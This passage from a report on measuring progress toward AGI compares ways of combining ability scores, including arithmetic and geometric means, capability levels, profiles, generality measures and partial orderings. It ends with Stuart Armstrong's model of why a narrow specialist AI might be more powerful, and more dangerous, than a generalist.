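The ten abilities come from patterns in how people's scores vary, so applying them to machines assumes that machine abilities divide in the same ways. A person who knew as much as GPT-5 but could form no new lasting memories would probably have a brain injury, whereas this combination was normal for language models at the time. Correlations between benchmarks can't show that the assumption is true.

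Some of a model's abilities can also substitute for others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use a very long working memory to compensate for missing long-term storage, and internet search to compensate for unreliable recall of facts. They regard these as workarounds that hide weaknesses, but a tester who counts the search tool as part of the system would see it as a strength.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. But an arithmetic mean lets high scores offset low ones, so a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else. They acknowledge that such a system would be severely limited and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

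### Stricter averages

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati recalculates the two totals with lower exponents, so that strengths make up less for weaknesses. To avoid relying on one exponent, he also averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. He uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
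| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores 0 for storing memories, so its geometric mean should also be 0. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from breaking down, and the result depends heavily on that number. If the minimum were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%.

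Averaging over exponents still requires someone to choose the range. If any score is zero, nearly all negative exponents give a result close to 0, so including them roughly halves the average. Averaged over exponents from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would score about 46% instead of 24%.

Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its lower figure of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks, close to its lower figure of 7%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the test. In Fourati's own data, the slightly newer GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 but 94% on a mathematics competition. Comparing with the mathematics score would suggest that even the arithmetic mean was too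 low.

Fourati's measure does help show where progress matters. In his example, GPT-5's score for storing memories rises from 0 to 30%. This would raise the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, from 58% to 61%, but would raise the geometric mean from 16%, as he calculates it, to about 55%. A developer trying to raise the geometric mean should therefore work on GPT-5's memory first, whereas improving its hearing could raise the arithmetic mean just as well.

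The choice of average can also reverse the ranking of real models. Fourati applies his method to 17 benchmark results that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. On these benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. GPT-5.1 did better on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. Its geometric mean is lower mainly because it scored 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both averages. The ranking by geometric mean is more useful to someone who needs a model to operate a computer, but misleading to someone who only wants answers to written questions.

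### Levels instead of a total

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sort systems by performance and generality rather than by a percentage of AGI. The lowest level of AI, "Emerging", means performing as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They also classify each system as narrow or general. They placed the leading language models of September 2023, including ChatGPT, at "Emerging AGI" because the models were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

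To earn a general rating, a system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. If "most" means more than half, this rule works like a median. The median of 100, 100 and 0 is 100, so the specialist's missing ability wouldn't lower its rating, and it would rank above the all-rounder. If "most" meant nine tasks in ten, the all-rounder would rank higher.

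The levels also depend on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate speakers. A system that plays chess as well as a typical club player might be at the 50th percentile of club players but above the 95th percentile of all adults.

Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. They think a body might turn out to be necessary for learning some things about the world. But their scheme has only two categories of generality, so a language model and a robot that could also cook would count as equally general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead divides generality into several levels, up to a system that can do every human cognitive task.

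### Keeping the scores apart

Another option is to report a capability profile, which lists ability scores separately instead of combining them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing output such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Shane Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence, co-wrote both this paper and the one by Morris and colleagues.

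For each faculty, a tester would work out what percentage of people the system outperforms. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, doing the same tasks with the same tools. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

Even with a profile, the tester has to merge many tasks into one score for each faculty, and readers will want to know what the ten scores mean together. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, it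 would be one in 11. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

A profile of abilities also depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because the parts are often hard to separate. But if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test meant to measure its memory for history measures its ability to search instead.

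A profile is most useful when it predicts performance on new tasks. The ADeLe project, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates how much each test question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. It then estimates the highest level of each demand that a model can usually meet. Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 and chemistry up to level 2. It will probably fail a question that requires level 3 in both, even though its average level is 3.

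### Separating generality from capability

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring generality separately from capability. Dhar and colleagues use a version of this method, which starts by sorting tasks by difficulty and plotting how often a system succeeds at each level. On this account, a general system succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails, while a less general one fails at some easy tasks but succeeds at some hard ones.

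Dhar and colleagues measure how widely a system's successes are spread around their average difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by this spread:

spread² = Σ (h − average h of the successes)² × success rate at h

Here h is the difficulty, and the sum (an integral in their version) covers every level. The table applies the formula to three invented systems at ten levels of difficulty.

| System | Success at levels 1–5 | Success at levels 6–10 | Average | Spread | Generality |
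|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

Systems A and B have the same average, but A can do any task up to level 5, while B might do every verbal task and no spatial ones. The formula rates A as twice as general, which seems right, and someone who has to rely on a system would want to know about this difference.

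But C succeeds at everything and gets the lowest generality score because its successes extend over more levels, so the measure doesn't fully separate generality from capability. Measuring how sharply a system's success rate falls as tasks get harder would fit the original idea better, since a system that does everything up to its limit would get the highest score wherever that limit was.

Either version needs a scale of difficulty that suits every system. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires, but those resources depend on which system performs it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend is the reverse. A scale based on human effort would make many machines' abilities look uneven, even if they were consistent on a scale based on the resources each machine needs.

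### Systems that can't be ranked

One can also compare systems without combining their scores. Under a partial ordering, one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. If each system is better at something, neither ranks above the other. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for something similar when comparing minds with different resources.

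If one system is at least as good as another at everything, it ranks at least as high under every reasonable average. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 in this sense. But if each of two systems is better at something, either can rank first when the average gives enough weight to what it does better. The chess program, the plumber and the language model from the start of this report can't be ranked, because each is best at something and changing the weights could put any of them first.

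The disadvantage is that a tiny difference can prevent a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro beats the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks in Fourati's data. It also beats GPT-5.1 on 16 of them, often by a wide margin, but loses on one coding benchmark by 76.2 to 76.3, so strictly neither model ranks above the other. A tester could treat small differences, such as those of less than a point, as ties, but would have to choose the margin.

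Longer lists of tasks make the problem worse. If two systems were equally likely to win each task and the results were independent, the chance that one of them would win every task would be one in four with three tasks and one in 65,536 with 17. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so one system wins every task much more often than that. A strong general factor therefore makes more systems comparable.

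### When a specialist is more powerful

People sometimes judge how dangerous an AI could be by its generality, assuming that a system with one narrow skill can't do much harm. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong questions this with a simple model. It scores a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get the system's power. Armstrong chose multiplication because a being very weak in one area would probably lose to a more general rival. The product ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, so it penalises uneven scores.

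He then supposes that three designs take the same effort to build.

| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins despite the penalty, because the builder gains 90 points of social intelligence by giving up only 5 points in each of the other areas. This result depends on the scores chosen. If the same effort raised social intelligence only to 40, the specialist and the generalist would tie at 1,000. If the specialist's two weaker scores were 3 instead of 5, its power would be 900 and the generalist would win. The specialist therefore still needs a minimum of ability in every area.

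Armstrong also has to assume that engineers can't easily connect specialists to each other. In his example, combining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) with a spatial one (5, 100, 5) produces a system with scores of only 21, 21 and 5, and a power of 2,205. If the combined system kept both strengths, it would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. Generality would then be very valuable, even if the best way to build a general system was to connect specialists.

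Armstrong added the model to his post after the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the original version. That version had questioned whether building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a good way to master one field. Wei Dai argued that this approach works for humans, who start from a general base and learn to specialise in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields. If building specialists directly were easier, he said, one would expect evolution to have filled these niches with specialised species before humans arrived.

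Armstrong replied that evolution may not be a good guide to AI, and that humans aren't very general by any standard that doesn't favour humans. He suggested that humans succeeded because even a little understanding and planning helps a lot, especially when each generation can build on what earlier ones learned. He also thought that the correlations between human abilities reflect separate specialised abilities, and that AIs need not have the same correlations.

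His reply only weakens the evidence from evolution. Evolution never selected for chemical engineering, so the absence of a species of chemical engineers is little evidence of how hard it would be to build one. But humans learned chemical engineering without evolving for it, which shows that general ability can be an effective base for acquiring a specialised skill. His claim that a little understanding goes a long way arguably supports Wei Dai, since it suggests that even modest generality is very valuable.

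The model is an illustration, not evidence about what AIs cost to build. Armstrong still considered general intelligence possible and the most worrying kind. One commenter argued that a general system is more worrying because it can search through many ways to take power for the easiest, while a narrow system has only one way, which has to work. But Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might have only the bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

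A low score for generality is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues list types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can create a virus capable of causing a pandemic and one that can carry out cyberattacks on power grids. Neither would need a high total score across their ten abilities.

Another commenter pointed out that a person can supply the abilities a narrow system lacks. In Armstrong's model, a tool with scores of 100, 0 and 0 has no power by itself, and a person with a score of 10 in each area has a power of 1,000. If the person can make full use of the tool, their combined scores are 100, 10 and 10, which give a power of 10,000. Anyone assessing the danger has to consider the tool's strongest abilities and who might use it, because neither the average nor the minimum of the tool's own scores measures this risk.
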